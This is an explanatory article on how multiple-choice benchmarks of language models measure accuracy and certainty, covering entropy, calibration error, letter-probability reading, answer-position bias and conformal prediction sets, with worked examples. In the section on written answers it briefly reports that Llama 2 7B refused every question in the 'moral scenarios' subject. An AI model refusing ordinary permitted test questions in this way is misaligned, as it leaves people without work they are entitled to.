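# Accuracy and certainty in multiple-choice tests of language models, and metrics built on prediction-set size

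## Accuracy and certainty in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions, each with a few options and one correct answer, that researchers use to compare language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next). The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions on which the model rates the correct option most probable. Accuracy does not measure how probable the model rated its top option or how close the others came. Some researchers argue that this omission matters because one model can be more accurate than another and still be less certain of its answers. This argument is hard to assess, mostly because "certain" can mean at least four different things.

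### What the score records

The best-known test of this kind is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled from practice exams and other free material online. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Every question has four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. One of the easier items asks how many numbers there are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. (The answer is 76.)

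Hendrycks and colleagues prompted each model with a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples, and the new question with its options, followed by the word "Answer:". The model assigns each of the letters A, B, C and D a probability of coming next, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly. A correct answer counts the same whether its probability was 0.26 or 0.99.

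In 2020 this was enough to tell models apart. The largest version of GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions scored near chance. People without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess. The best models have since passed that mark, and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists MMLU as saturated, with leading models consistently above 90%. Its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, is also nearing saturation. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the top 15 models all score above 87% and the best scores 91.2%. A second measurement that could separate models becomes attractive when 15 of them score within about four points of each other.

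### Two models, one answer

Take a single question whose correct answer is A, and two models that both choose A.

| | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Second model | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.98 | 3.95 |

The probabilities start out as raw scores, called logits, which can be any positive or negative numbers. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

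$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit for option *k*. Logits of 3.81, 0.92, 0.41 and 0, for example, give exponentials of about 45, 2.5, 1.5 and 1. These add up to 50, and dividing by 50 gives the first model's row. Only the differences between logits matter: adding 10 to all four would leave the probabilities as they were.

Entropy condenses a row of probabilities into one number for how spread out it is:

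$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

For the first model, the four terms are 0.137, 0.216, 0.152 and 0.113, which sum to 0.62 bits. For the second, the sum is 1.98 bits, just under the maximum of 2 for four equal probabilities. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the perplexity, which is more intuitive than bits. It ranges from 1 to the number of options and can be read as the effective number of options the model has not ruled out. The perplexity is about 1.5 for the first model and 3.95 for the second, where four equal probabilities would give 4.

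Both models score one point for accuracy on this question. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024) motivate *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* with a similar pair of models, which they compare to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of understanding.

The comparison is fair but limited, because entropy doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. If the first model had put 0.90 on B and 0.05 on A, its answer would be wrong, but its entropy would still be 0.62 bits and its perplexity 1.53, since neither depends on which letter has which probability. This is Ye and colleagues' main objection to entropy as a measure of uncertainty.

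### Four meanings of certainty

The simplest meaning of certainty is the top probability, 0.90 for the first model and 0.30 for the second. Machine-learning papers usually call it confidence. The second meaning is entropy, which often but not always ranks questions in the same order. A model with probabilities 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 has narrowed the question down to two options and has a perplexity of 2.2. One with 0.50, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.16 has the same top probability but a perplexity of 3.5. Both measures are convenient because they can be computed for a single question without knowing the right answer, but for the same reason neither is evidence that the model's probabilities can be trusted.

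Calibration, the third meaning, again requires the answer key. Under the definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), about 80 of 100 predictions, each made with a confidence of 0.8, should be correct. Calibration is a property of a model on a whole set of questions, so it does not apply to a single answer.

The standard summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

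$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m* and *n* is the total number of answers. An invented model that answers 100 questions might look like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
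| 0.3 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.35 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.09. The model is overconfident in the first two bins and underconfident in the third. Over all 100 answers, its average confidence is 0.77 and its accuracy is 0.72. The difference is only 0.05 because the underconfidence in the third bin partly offsets the overconfidence in the other two. ECE prevents this cancellation between bins by taking the absolute gap in each one. A known weakness of ECE is that the result depends on where the bin edges fall.

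The fourth meaning is the size of a prediction set. Conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out questions with known answers, replaces the model's single answer with a set of options built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate, usually 90%. The average number of options in these sets is the set size, and researchers read a larger set size as less certainty. (The held-out questions are called the "calibration set", but they have nothing to do with calibration in the sense just given.) The simplest version keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.21, the first model's set for the question above would be A alone and the second's would be A, B and C. But each model gets its own cut-off, which depends on how it did on the held-out questions. If the first model's cut-off were 0.02, its set would hold all four options, even though it gives A a probability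 of 0.90.

### How they come apart

A model can be confident and wrong. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3 how many chromosomes all human somatic cells contain, it answered 23 with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, in 23 pairs. GPT-3 often made confident errors of this kind, giving an answer that would have been right for a closely related question. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's average confidence in a subject was only weakly related to its accuracy in that subject, and the two differed by up to 24 percentage points.

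A model can also be unsure and well calibrated. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence *q* and is right on a share *a* of them. All its answers fall into one bin, so its ECE is |*a* − *q*|. Suppose the second model from the table above gives its top option 0.30 on every question and is right 30% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but it is close to useless, because it is barely better than guessing and its confidence doesn't show which of its answers are right.

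Differences in accuracy can distort comparisons of calibration between models. Suppose two models both claim 0.90 confidence on every question, but one is right on 60% of questions and the other on 80%. By the same formula, their ECEs are 0.30 and 0.10, so the second looks better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Yang and colleagues found this effect in real data. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of models, a larger lead in accuracy tended to go with a larger apparent lead in calibration (a correlation of −0.67, negative because lower ECE is better). When they restricted the comparison to questions that both models got right or both got wrong, the calibration ranking of the two models often reversed.

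Raw calibration error has a built-in tendency to favour the more accurate model, but a test using multiple-choice questions on Finnish patient records went the other way. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B had the highest accuracy, 95.7%, with an ECE of 0.123. Llama-3.3-70B, a later model of the same size, had 95.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.039. Llama-3.1-70B's larger error came mostly from underconfidence. A model that is right 95.7% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 4.3 points, by giving every answer a probability of 100%. At least 0.08 of the 0.123 must therefore come from answers that were right more often than their probabilities implied (a calculation made here from the two published figures).

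Most evidence from newer models concerns the confidence they state in words, because many companies don't release the underlying probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to attach a probability to each of their answers on 200 four-option questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong; lower is better). They stress that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated. The evidence for this difference is thin, since both models' Brier scores round to 0.103. More persuasively, five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score a model would get by picking options at random and stating 25% every time.

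Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, ran a larger test of the same kind, with ten models and 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Answers with higher stated confidence were generally right more often, but several models were strongly overconfident. On a second benchmark, whose questions include images, all eight models tested were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated model on MMLU-Pro, overstated its accuracy on the second benchmark by 10.1 points, and the worst gap was 59.6 points. Poorly calibrated confidence shouldn't be read as a probability, but it can still be used to rank answers as long as higher confidence goes with more correct answers.

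### The claim and its users

In their survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) write that "high model accuracy does not necessarily imply high certainty" and that in some cases the two are inversely correlated. They are summarising Ye and colleagues, who measure certainty by set size, the fourth of the meanings above. The findings on ECE and stated confidence make the claim more plausible but don't test it, because a model could be badly calibrated and have small sets, or well calibrated and have large ones.

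The two parts also need different amounts of evidence. A few accurate models with large prediction sets would be enough to support the first. The second, an inverse correlation, requires certainty to tend to fall as accuracy rises across models, and a few pairs in which the more accurate model is less certain wouldn't establish that. Ye and colleagues are more careful, writing that more accurate models "may exhibit lower certainty". They also grant that one would expect the opposite. A model that can answer more of the questions correctly should need fewer options in its prediction sets.

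Many systems have to decide what to do with each answer, and average accuracy doesn't help with that. Guo and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its vision network can't determine whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic network, which should hand uncertain cases to a doctor. ffrench-Constant and colleagues list similar uses of certainty for language models: passing a hard question to a stronger model, declining to answer, or asking a person to check.

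Which kind of certainty matters depends on the use. A clinic that accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.9 and reviews the rest needs good calibration in that range. With the invented model in the table above, it would accept 50 answers and expect two or three errors based on the stated confidence, but get five. A clinic that wants a shortlist of diagnoses containing the right one nine times in ten needs the list to be short, because each extra option takes a doctor time to consider. For that clinic, a model with higher accuracy but longer shortlists could well be the worse choice.

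## Reading probabilities off the answer letters

Both clinics need a probability for each option, but a language model outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and its vocabulary has tens of thousands of them. The usual solution, as in Hendrycks and colleagues' MMLU tests, is to prompt the model for an answer letter and look only at the probabilities of the letters.

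### The procedure

In Ye and colleagues' version, the prompt gives the question and lists six options, A to F. The last two are always "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never correct. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and at that last position the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. Ye and colleagues keep only the logits for the six letters and apply softmax to them. They then use all six probabilities to build the prediction sets.

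Applying softmax to the letters alone gives the same result as dividing each letter's probability in the full vocabulary by the total for all the letters:

$$p_k = \frac{P(k)}{P(A)+P(B)+\dots+P(F)}$$

So $p_k$ is the probability of letter *k* given that the next token is one of the answer letters. It doesn't reflect how likely the model was to produce one of those letters. For example, on a four-option question, a model might give A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.009, 0.0005, 0.0003 and 0.0002, with the other 99% on words such as "The" and "Sure". After rescaling, the letters have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the same as for the confident first model in the previous section.

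This happens in practice. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, checked how often the single likeliest next token was a valid letter. They tested instruction-tuned models, which are models given further training to follow requests and hold conversations. They then repeated the test with a fixed phrase at the start of the model's reply, "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", which the model had to continue. The MMLU results for four models were:

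| Model | Likeliest token is a letter | Same, with phrase | Accuracy, letters only | Same, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B would have written something other than an answer letter on nine questions in ten, yet comparing the probabilities of the letters alone still gave 63.1% accuracy. The relative sizes of very small probabilities evidently carry most of the information about the answer, but they are less reliable as confidence levels. Adding the phrase reduced Llama's calibration error on MMLU (by a variant of ECE without fixed bins) from 0.206 to 0.129. On a test of moral decisions, however, it lowered Gemma-7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%.

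Ye and colleagues put solved examples in their prompts, five for MMLU, which show the model the format and probably move most of the probability onto the letters. But more probability on the letters doesn't by itself mean better answers. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) explains that listing the options in a prompt makes a model give those words more probability, without necessarily making it better at choosing among them.

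The handling of the space after "Answer:" can affect both accuracy and calibration. Many models have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front, and researchers disagree about which to read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two on 15 models. Reading the letter together with its space raised MMLU accuracy for every model, though often by less than a point, and the largest gain on any benchmark was over 11 points. It also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the letter alone, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space included. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B, including the space lowered ECE from 0.074 to 0.017.

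### Three prompts for the same question

Ye and colleagues found in early tests that results depended on the wording of the prompt, so they averaged results over three prompts. The base prompt has only the solved examples, the question and the options. The shared-instruction prompt adds that the questions are multiple-choice, with six potential answers and only one correct, and tells the model to output only the option. The task-specific prompt describes the task instead. For summarisation, for example, it says that the right option accurately summarises the document without made-up information.

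They published separate results for the three forms on the summarisation task, where the model picks the right summary of a news article. Each cell gives accuracy, then set size computed with LAC, one of their two scoring rules.

| Model | Base | Shared instruction | Task-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | 73.19%, 1.40 | 69.87%, 1.46 | 71.35%, 1.42 |
| Qwen-72B | 58.30%, 1.70 | 61.08%, 1.67 | 62.51%, 1.61 |
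| Llama-2-70B | 56.66%, 2.08 | 56.18%, 2.21 | 59.38%, 2.18 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 55.60%, 2.10 | 56.66%, 2.03 | 56.34%, 2.18 |

Ye and colleagues call the differences generally marginal. That is fair for Yi-34B, which leads under every prompt, but less so for Llama-2-70B and DeepSeek-67B, whose order in accuracy depends on the prompt. In a small reversal, the task-specific prompt gives Llama-2-70B higher accuracy than the base prompt but also larger sets. If rewording a prompt can raise both accuracy and set size for one model, a gap of 0.1 in set size between two models is weak evidence that one of them is less certain. Averaging over three prompts reduces this problem, but three prompts cover few of the ways to word a question.

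Leaving out the solved examples had a larger effect. Averaged over the benchmark's five tasks, Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell from 72.24% to 63.55% and its set size rose from 2.16 to 2.72. Yi-34B lost little accuracy (81.46% to 80.10%), and its set size fell slightly, from 1.93 to 1.88.

### Bias towards particular letters

A model may also give a letter extra probability regardless of the option next to it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, drew 1,000 MMLU questions with the correct answers split evenly among the four letters. Llama-30B chose A on 34.6% of them and D on 15.8%. Moving every correct answer to A raised its accuracy on MMLU from 53.1% to 68.2%, and moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 leaned towards C, and its accuracy ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on which letter held the correct answers.

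Such a bias could come from the letter itself or from the option's position in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be labelled C, and in another test removed the letters and had the model choose by the text of the options. They grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this was 5.5 points originally, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters, so most of that model's bias came from the letters. In some other models, much of the bias remained without letters, so position matters too, but irregularly.

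Their correction, called PriDe, assumes that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to a product of two parts:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{option text})$$

Suppose the prior for A to D is 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probabilities based on the option texts alone are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The products are 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.36, 0.27, 0.18 and 0.18. The model answers A, although D is twice as probable as any other option based on the texts alone.

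To estimate the prior, PriDe takes a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and asks each one several times, rotating the option texts so that each appears once beside each letter. It then averages the logarithm of each letter's probability over the rotations. The texts contribute equally to every letter's average, so any remaining difference between letters is due to the prior. For the other questions, PriDe divides each letter's probability by that letter's prior. This requires no answer key, but it assumes that the bias doesn't depend on the content of the options.

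Later work has found the bias in newer models, though not always in the same direction. In four-option tests in *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and LLaMA models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to choose the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to choose options towards the end of the list, so a bias measured on four options may not carry over to six. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some models avoid D rather than favour A. It also reports that accuracy averaged over all four positions of the correct answer was almost the same as on the ordinary test, whose answer key was roughly balanced.

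The answer key in Ye and colleagues' benchmark is also close to balanced over A to D, so letter bias shouldn't raise or lower a model's accuracy much by luck. Set size is less protected, because a bias against D lowers the probability of the correct option whenever it is D, and the cut-off then has to be looser to keep enough of those options in the sets.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) points out that the common measures of bias don't check whether a model changes its answer when the same options are reordered. Repeating a question with its options in a different order checks this and can also correct the answer. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system that answered questions about scientific literature chose D on 22 of 50 questions. Its developers then asked each question with the options in three different orders and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a separate set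 of development questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, but only two answers changed.

Scoring the text of each option avoids using letters. *JET* (2026) does this by computing the probability of each token in an option's text over the full vocabulary. However, Zheng and colleagues found that removing the letters usually lowered accuracy, which helps explain why letters remain the standard.

### The first token and the written answer

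An instruction-tuned model can also write out its reply, which may name a different option from the most probable letter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two on MMLU for six models, using a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in each reply. Although the prompt asked for a single letter, the two disagreed on 9.0% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% for Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B scored 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its letter probabilities. It also refused to answer any question in the subject "moral scenarios". Letter probabilities can't show such refusals, because one letter always has the highest probability.

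Some of the mismatch arises because the answer letter isn't always the first token of the reply. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma-7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", which made the letter the third token. Its accuracy was 30.2% when measured by the first token and 50.8% when measured by the written answer. Reading the third token instead helped slightly, but the written answers were still more stable. When the options were reordered, the entropy of Gemma's answers over repeated runs was 0.87 bits by letter probabilities and 0.56 bits by written text. For Mistral-7B, which nearly always began with a letter, both figures were 0.52 bits.

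These are old models, and the problem mainly affects instruction-tuned models prompted without solved examples. Base models have had no such training, so they have no conversational habits to interfere. But Ye and colleagues also tested chat versions, in one setup with the whole prompt converted to a chat format, and found that these tended to have larger prediction sets. Some of that increase could come from reading the letter probabilities at a point where the model was about to write something other than an answer letter.

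Instruction tuning does seem to harm calibration even when the letters are read with care. *Mind the Gap* includes four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tested on MMLU without solved examples. With the better treatment of the space, the figures were:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9% | 68.7% | 0.005 | 0.038 |
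| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.6% | 82.6% | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.0% | 57.8% | 0.017 | 0.204 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.3% | 60.1% | 0.005 | 0.120 |

The tuned version had the larger error in every pair. For Gemma and Mistral, accuracy barely changed while ECE rose more than tenfold (calculated for this report), so tuning affected the probabilities far more than the answers.

A newer result suggests how this might happen. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma 4 31B had to begin its solutions to school mathematics problems with each of its 20 most likely first tokens in turn. The base model's solutions were right 70.0% of the time when they began with the most likely token and 55.3% of the time when they began with the twentieth. The instruction-tuned model put nearly all its probability on one token, yet its solutions were about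 equally likely to be right whichever token they began with. These tokens were the first words of worked solutions rather than answer letters, but the result shows that tuning can make a first token almost certain for reasons that have little to do with being right.

### When the logits are hidden

Many companies don't give users their models' logits, though some give part of them. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for GPT-4o's 20 most likely next tokens, and that the answer letters were consistently among them. This is enough because the procedure uses only the answer letters' log-probabilities.

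When no probabilities are available, researchers can ask the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. Ye and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on their MMLU questions, sampling 50 answers per question and using only the base prompt. To check the method, they also applied it to Qwen-72B, whose logits they had.

| Model | Accuracy | Set size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
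| GPT-4 (sampling) | 81.75% | 1.65 | 90.41% |
| GPT-3.5 (sampling) | 62.99% | 3.05 | 89.98% |
| Qwen-72B (sampling) | 70.29% | 2.43 | 90.54% |
| Qwen-72B (logits) | 73.55% | 2.33 | 93.34% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that the approximation is of high quality. It is good enough for comparing these three models, which are far apart and rank the same way on accuracy and set size, but it would not be for close comparisons, because sampling lowered Qwen-72B's accuracy by more than three points. Its prediction sets also became larger while containing the right answer less often.

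Estimating probabilities by counting samples is imprecise. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48, the second will appear more often than the first in about a third of runs of 50 samples. An option with a probability of 0.01 won't appear in about 60% of runs. To avoid probabilities of zero, Ye and colleagues passed the frequencies through a softmax with an adjustable temperature, which controls how strongly the result favors the most frequent options. The choice of temperature also affects the probabilities. At a temperature of 1, an option chosen in all 50 samples would get a probability of only 0.35.

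In *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, Yang and Liu (2025) sampled 20 answers per question and tested whether their entropy could separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MMLU, the average AUROC over six models was 0.673 for sampling and 0.661 for logits. On MedQA's medical exam questions, both averages were about 0.60. Sampling therefore did about as well as logits, but neither method was very good at spotting errors. All six models were open, with at most 13 billion parameters and available logits, so the study simulated a closed model rather than testing one.

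An easier substitute is to have the model write down a likelihood for each option. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions with images. They checked the method by comparing GPT-4o mini's written likelihoods with its actual token probabilities on five datasets. They describe the agreement as moderate to strong, which overstates it, since the average correlation was 0.287 and the correlation on the hardest dataset, MMMU-Pro, was 0.044. The written likelihoods averaged 0.62, and the actual probabilities averaged 0.82.

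A more basic problem is that two models have the same published results on all six datasets in the main comparison. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy is 73% on every dataset and GPT-4o mini's is 62%, and each model's set sizes are identical to two decimal places. Yet in the same study's ordinary test, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 24.4% to 71.5%. Datasets that differ so much in difficulty can't plausibly give identical results, so these figures shouldn't be used to compare datasets or rank the two models. Gemini's figures do vary, but they come from the same weakly validated method.

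### Reasoning before the letter

Everything so far assumes that the model answers with a letter immediately. Many current models write out their reasoning first, which changes what the letter's probability means, because the model then predicts the letter from its own reasoning as well as the question. If it has just argued for C, it is almost certain to write C next, whether or not the argument was sound.

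The probability that a model ends up at letter *k* is a sum over all the lines of reasoning *r* that it might have written for question *q*:

$$P(k \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(k \mid q, r)$$

Reading the logits after one line of reasoning gives only the last factor, for one *r*. If a model reasons its way to A six times in ten and to B four times in ten, and each time gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99, a single reading shows 0.99 for the chosen letter, but the model's overall chance of answering A is about 0.60. Sampling many complete lines of reasoning and counting the final letters would recover the 0.60, but each sample requires generating a full solution. Yang and Liu drew one-token samples, so they didn't test this.

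*Mind the Gap* reports that step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU from 63.9% to 70.1%, but also raised its ECE from 0.005 to 0.038. The letter probabilities became less trustworthy, as one would expect if the letter mostly follows from the text before it. Five solved examples without reasoning gave 65.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.004. This is one small model prompted to reason, and the effect could be larger or smaller in models trained to reason at length.

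Reasoning doesn't reliably remove letter bias either. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 think step by step, the unevenness between letters on MMLU fell only from 5.5 to 4.5 points, and on a set of school science questions it stayed about the same. Asking a model to state its confidence avoids the letters and works with any model that can write a number, but Choi and colleagues tested newer models and found that the stated confidence is often far too high.

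## Turning probabilities into prediction sets

The letter probabilities rank the options, and conformal prediction determines how many to keep by setting a cut-off from each model's results on held-out questions. Keeping the top options until their probabilities add up to 90% would require accurate probabilities, which many models don't give.

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which calibrates on questions that were not used to train the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) also covers a "full" version, which is impractical for a large language model because it retrains the model for every candidate answer to each new question.

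### The procedure

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, break the method into four steps:

1. Choose a score $s(x,k)$ that is larger the worse option *k* fits question *x*.
2. Compute the score of the correct option on each of *n* calibration questions.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $\hat q$. Here α is the error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
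4. On a new question, score every option and keep those at or below the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{k : s(x,k) \le \hat q\}$$

The simplest score is one minus the option's probability:

$$s_{\text{LAC}}(x,k) = 1 - p_k(x)$$

LAC takes its name from *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, in which Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) studied the sets it produces. LAC keeps an option in the set if its probability is at least $1-\hat q$, so the same cut-off applies to every question.

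Here is an invented calibration set of nine four-option questions, with an error rate of 20% to keep the arithmetic short.

| Question | Probabilities, highest first | Rank of correct option | Its probability | LAC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 1st | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 1st | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.03, 0.02 | 1st | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.06, 0.04 | 1st | 0.75 | 0.25 |
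| 5 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03 | 1st | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 1st | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.52, 0.36, 0.08, 0.04 | 2nd | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 2nd | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | 3rd | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The threshold is the score in position ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, which is 0.70, so the probability cut-off is 0.30. On one test question, the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.88, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.02. Only A reaches 0.30, so the set contains only A. On a second question, the probabilities are 0.45, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.08, so the set contains A and B.

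### Why the sets contain the right answer often enough

The correct option on a test question also has a score, which is still unknown. With the nine calibration scores, that makes ten. If the test question was chosen at random from the ten questions, its score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set contains the correct option exactly when this score is at or below the eighth smallest calibration score, which means it is among the eight smallest of the ten. The probability of that is 8/10.

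For any *n*, if no two scores are equal, the same argument gives

$$P(\text{set contains the correct option}) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1}$$

This probability is at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). Ties between scores can only raise it. The formula uses *n* + 1 rather than *n* because the test question is ranked along with the *n* calibration questions. With an error rate of 10% and fewer than nine calibration questions, the required position is past the end of the list, so the prediction set must include all the options to guarantee 90% coverage.

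The same procedure can also be run by giving each option a p-value, as Campos and colleagues explain. The p-value is the share of ten scores, the nine calibration scores and the option's own, that are at least as large as the option's own. On the second test question, B has a LAC score of 0.68. Two calibration scores are at least that large, so its p-value is 3/10. C scores 0.85, and only one calibration score is at least that large, so its p-value is 2/10. The set includes the options whose p-value is above the error rate of 0.20, so it again keeps B and drops C. One advantage of p-values is that they can be calculated before choosing an error rate.

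The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. As Angelopoulos and Bates point out, it holds even if the scores are random noise, but then each set is a random selection of options large enough to reach the target. At 90% coverage, the sets would contain about 3.6 of the four options on average, which is too many to be useful.

The argument does need the calibration and test questions to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. So are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, although these aren't independent, since each question drawn changes what is left. A benchmark that researchers shuffle and split in half fits the second case. For each of their five tasks, Ye and colleagues use half of the 10,000 questions for calibration and half for testing.

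With a random split, the guarantee holds on the benchmark even if the benchmark doesn't represent other questions well. It also holds under some contamination. If the model saw part of the benchmark in training, the leaked questions are as likely to land in one half as in the other, so the 90% guarantee still applies to the test half. It might not apply to new questions from outside the benchmark. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) also requires that the calibration answers play no part in fitting the model or choosing the score. Trying ten scores on the calibration questions and keeping the one with the smallest sets would violate this condition.

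The 90% is also an average over random draws of the calibration set. Any one calibration set gives a cut-off that is somewhat too loose or too strict. The standard deviation of the resulting coverage is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. At an error rate of 10%, this is about 0.9 percentage points for 1,000 calibration questions and 0.4 for 5,000. For the nine questions above, at 20%, it is about 12 points. Measuring coverage on 5,000 test questions adds another 0.4 points of noise, so a measured coverage of 89.5% does not mean the method has failed. When Ye and colleagues varied the calibration set from 10% to 50% of the data, neither coverage nor set size changed much for the Llama-2 models they tried.

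### Easy and hard questions

Split conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over questions. It doesn't guarantee conditional coverage, which would mean a 90% chance that the prediction set contains the correct answer for each particular question.

Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard. The model's probabilities are 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01 on every easy question, and 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 on every hard one. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right, so the top option on an easy question is correct 95% of the time. At an error rate of 20% and with plenty of calibration questions, LAC's cut-off is 0.30. The easy questions then get one option and 95% coverage, while the hard ones get two options and 70% coverage. Overall coverage is 82.5%, slightly above the 80% target because so many questions share the same score,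 but coverage on the hard questions is 10 percentage points below the target.

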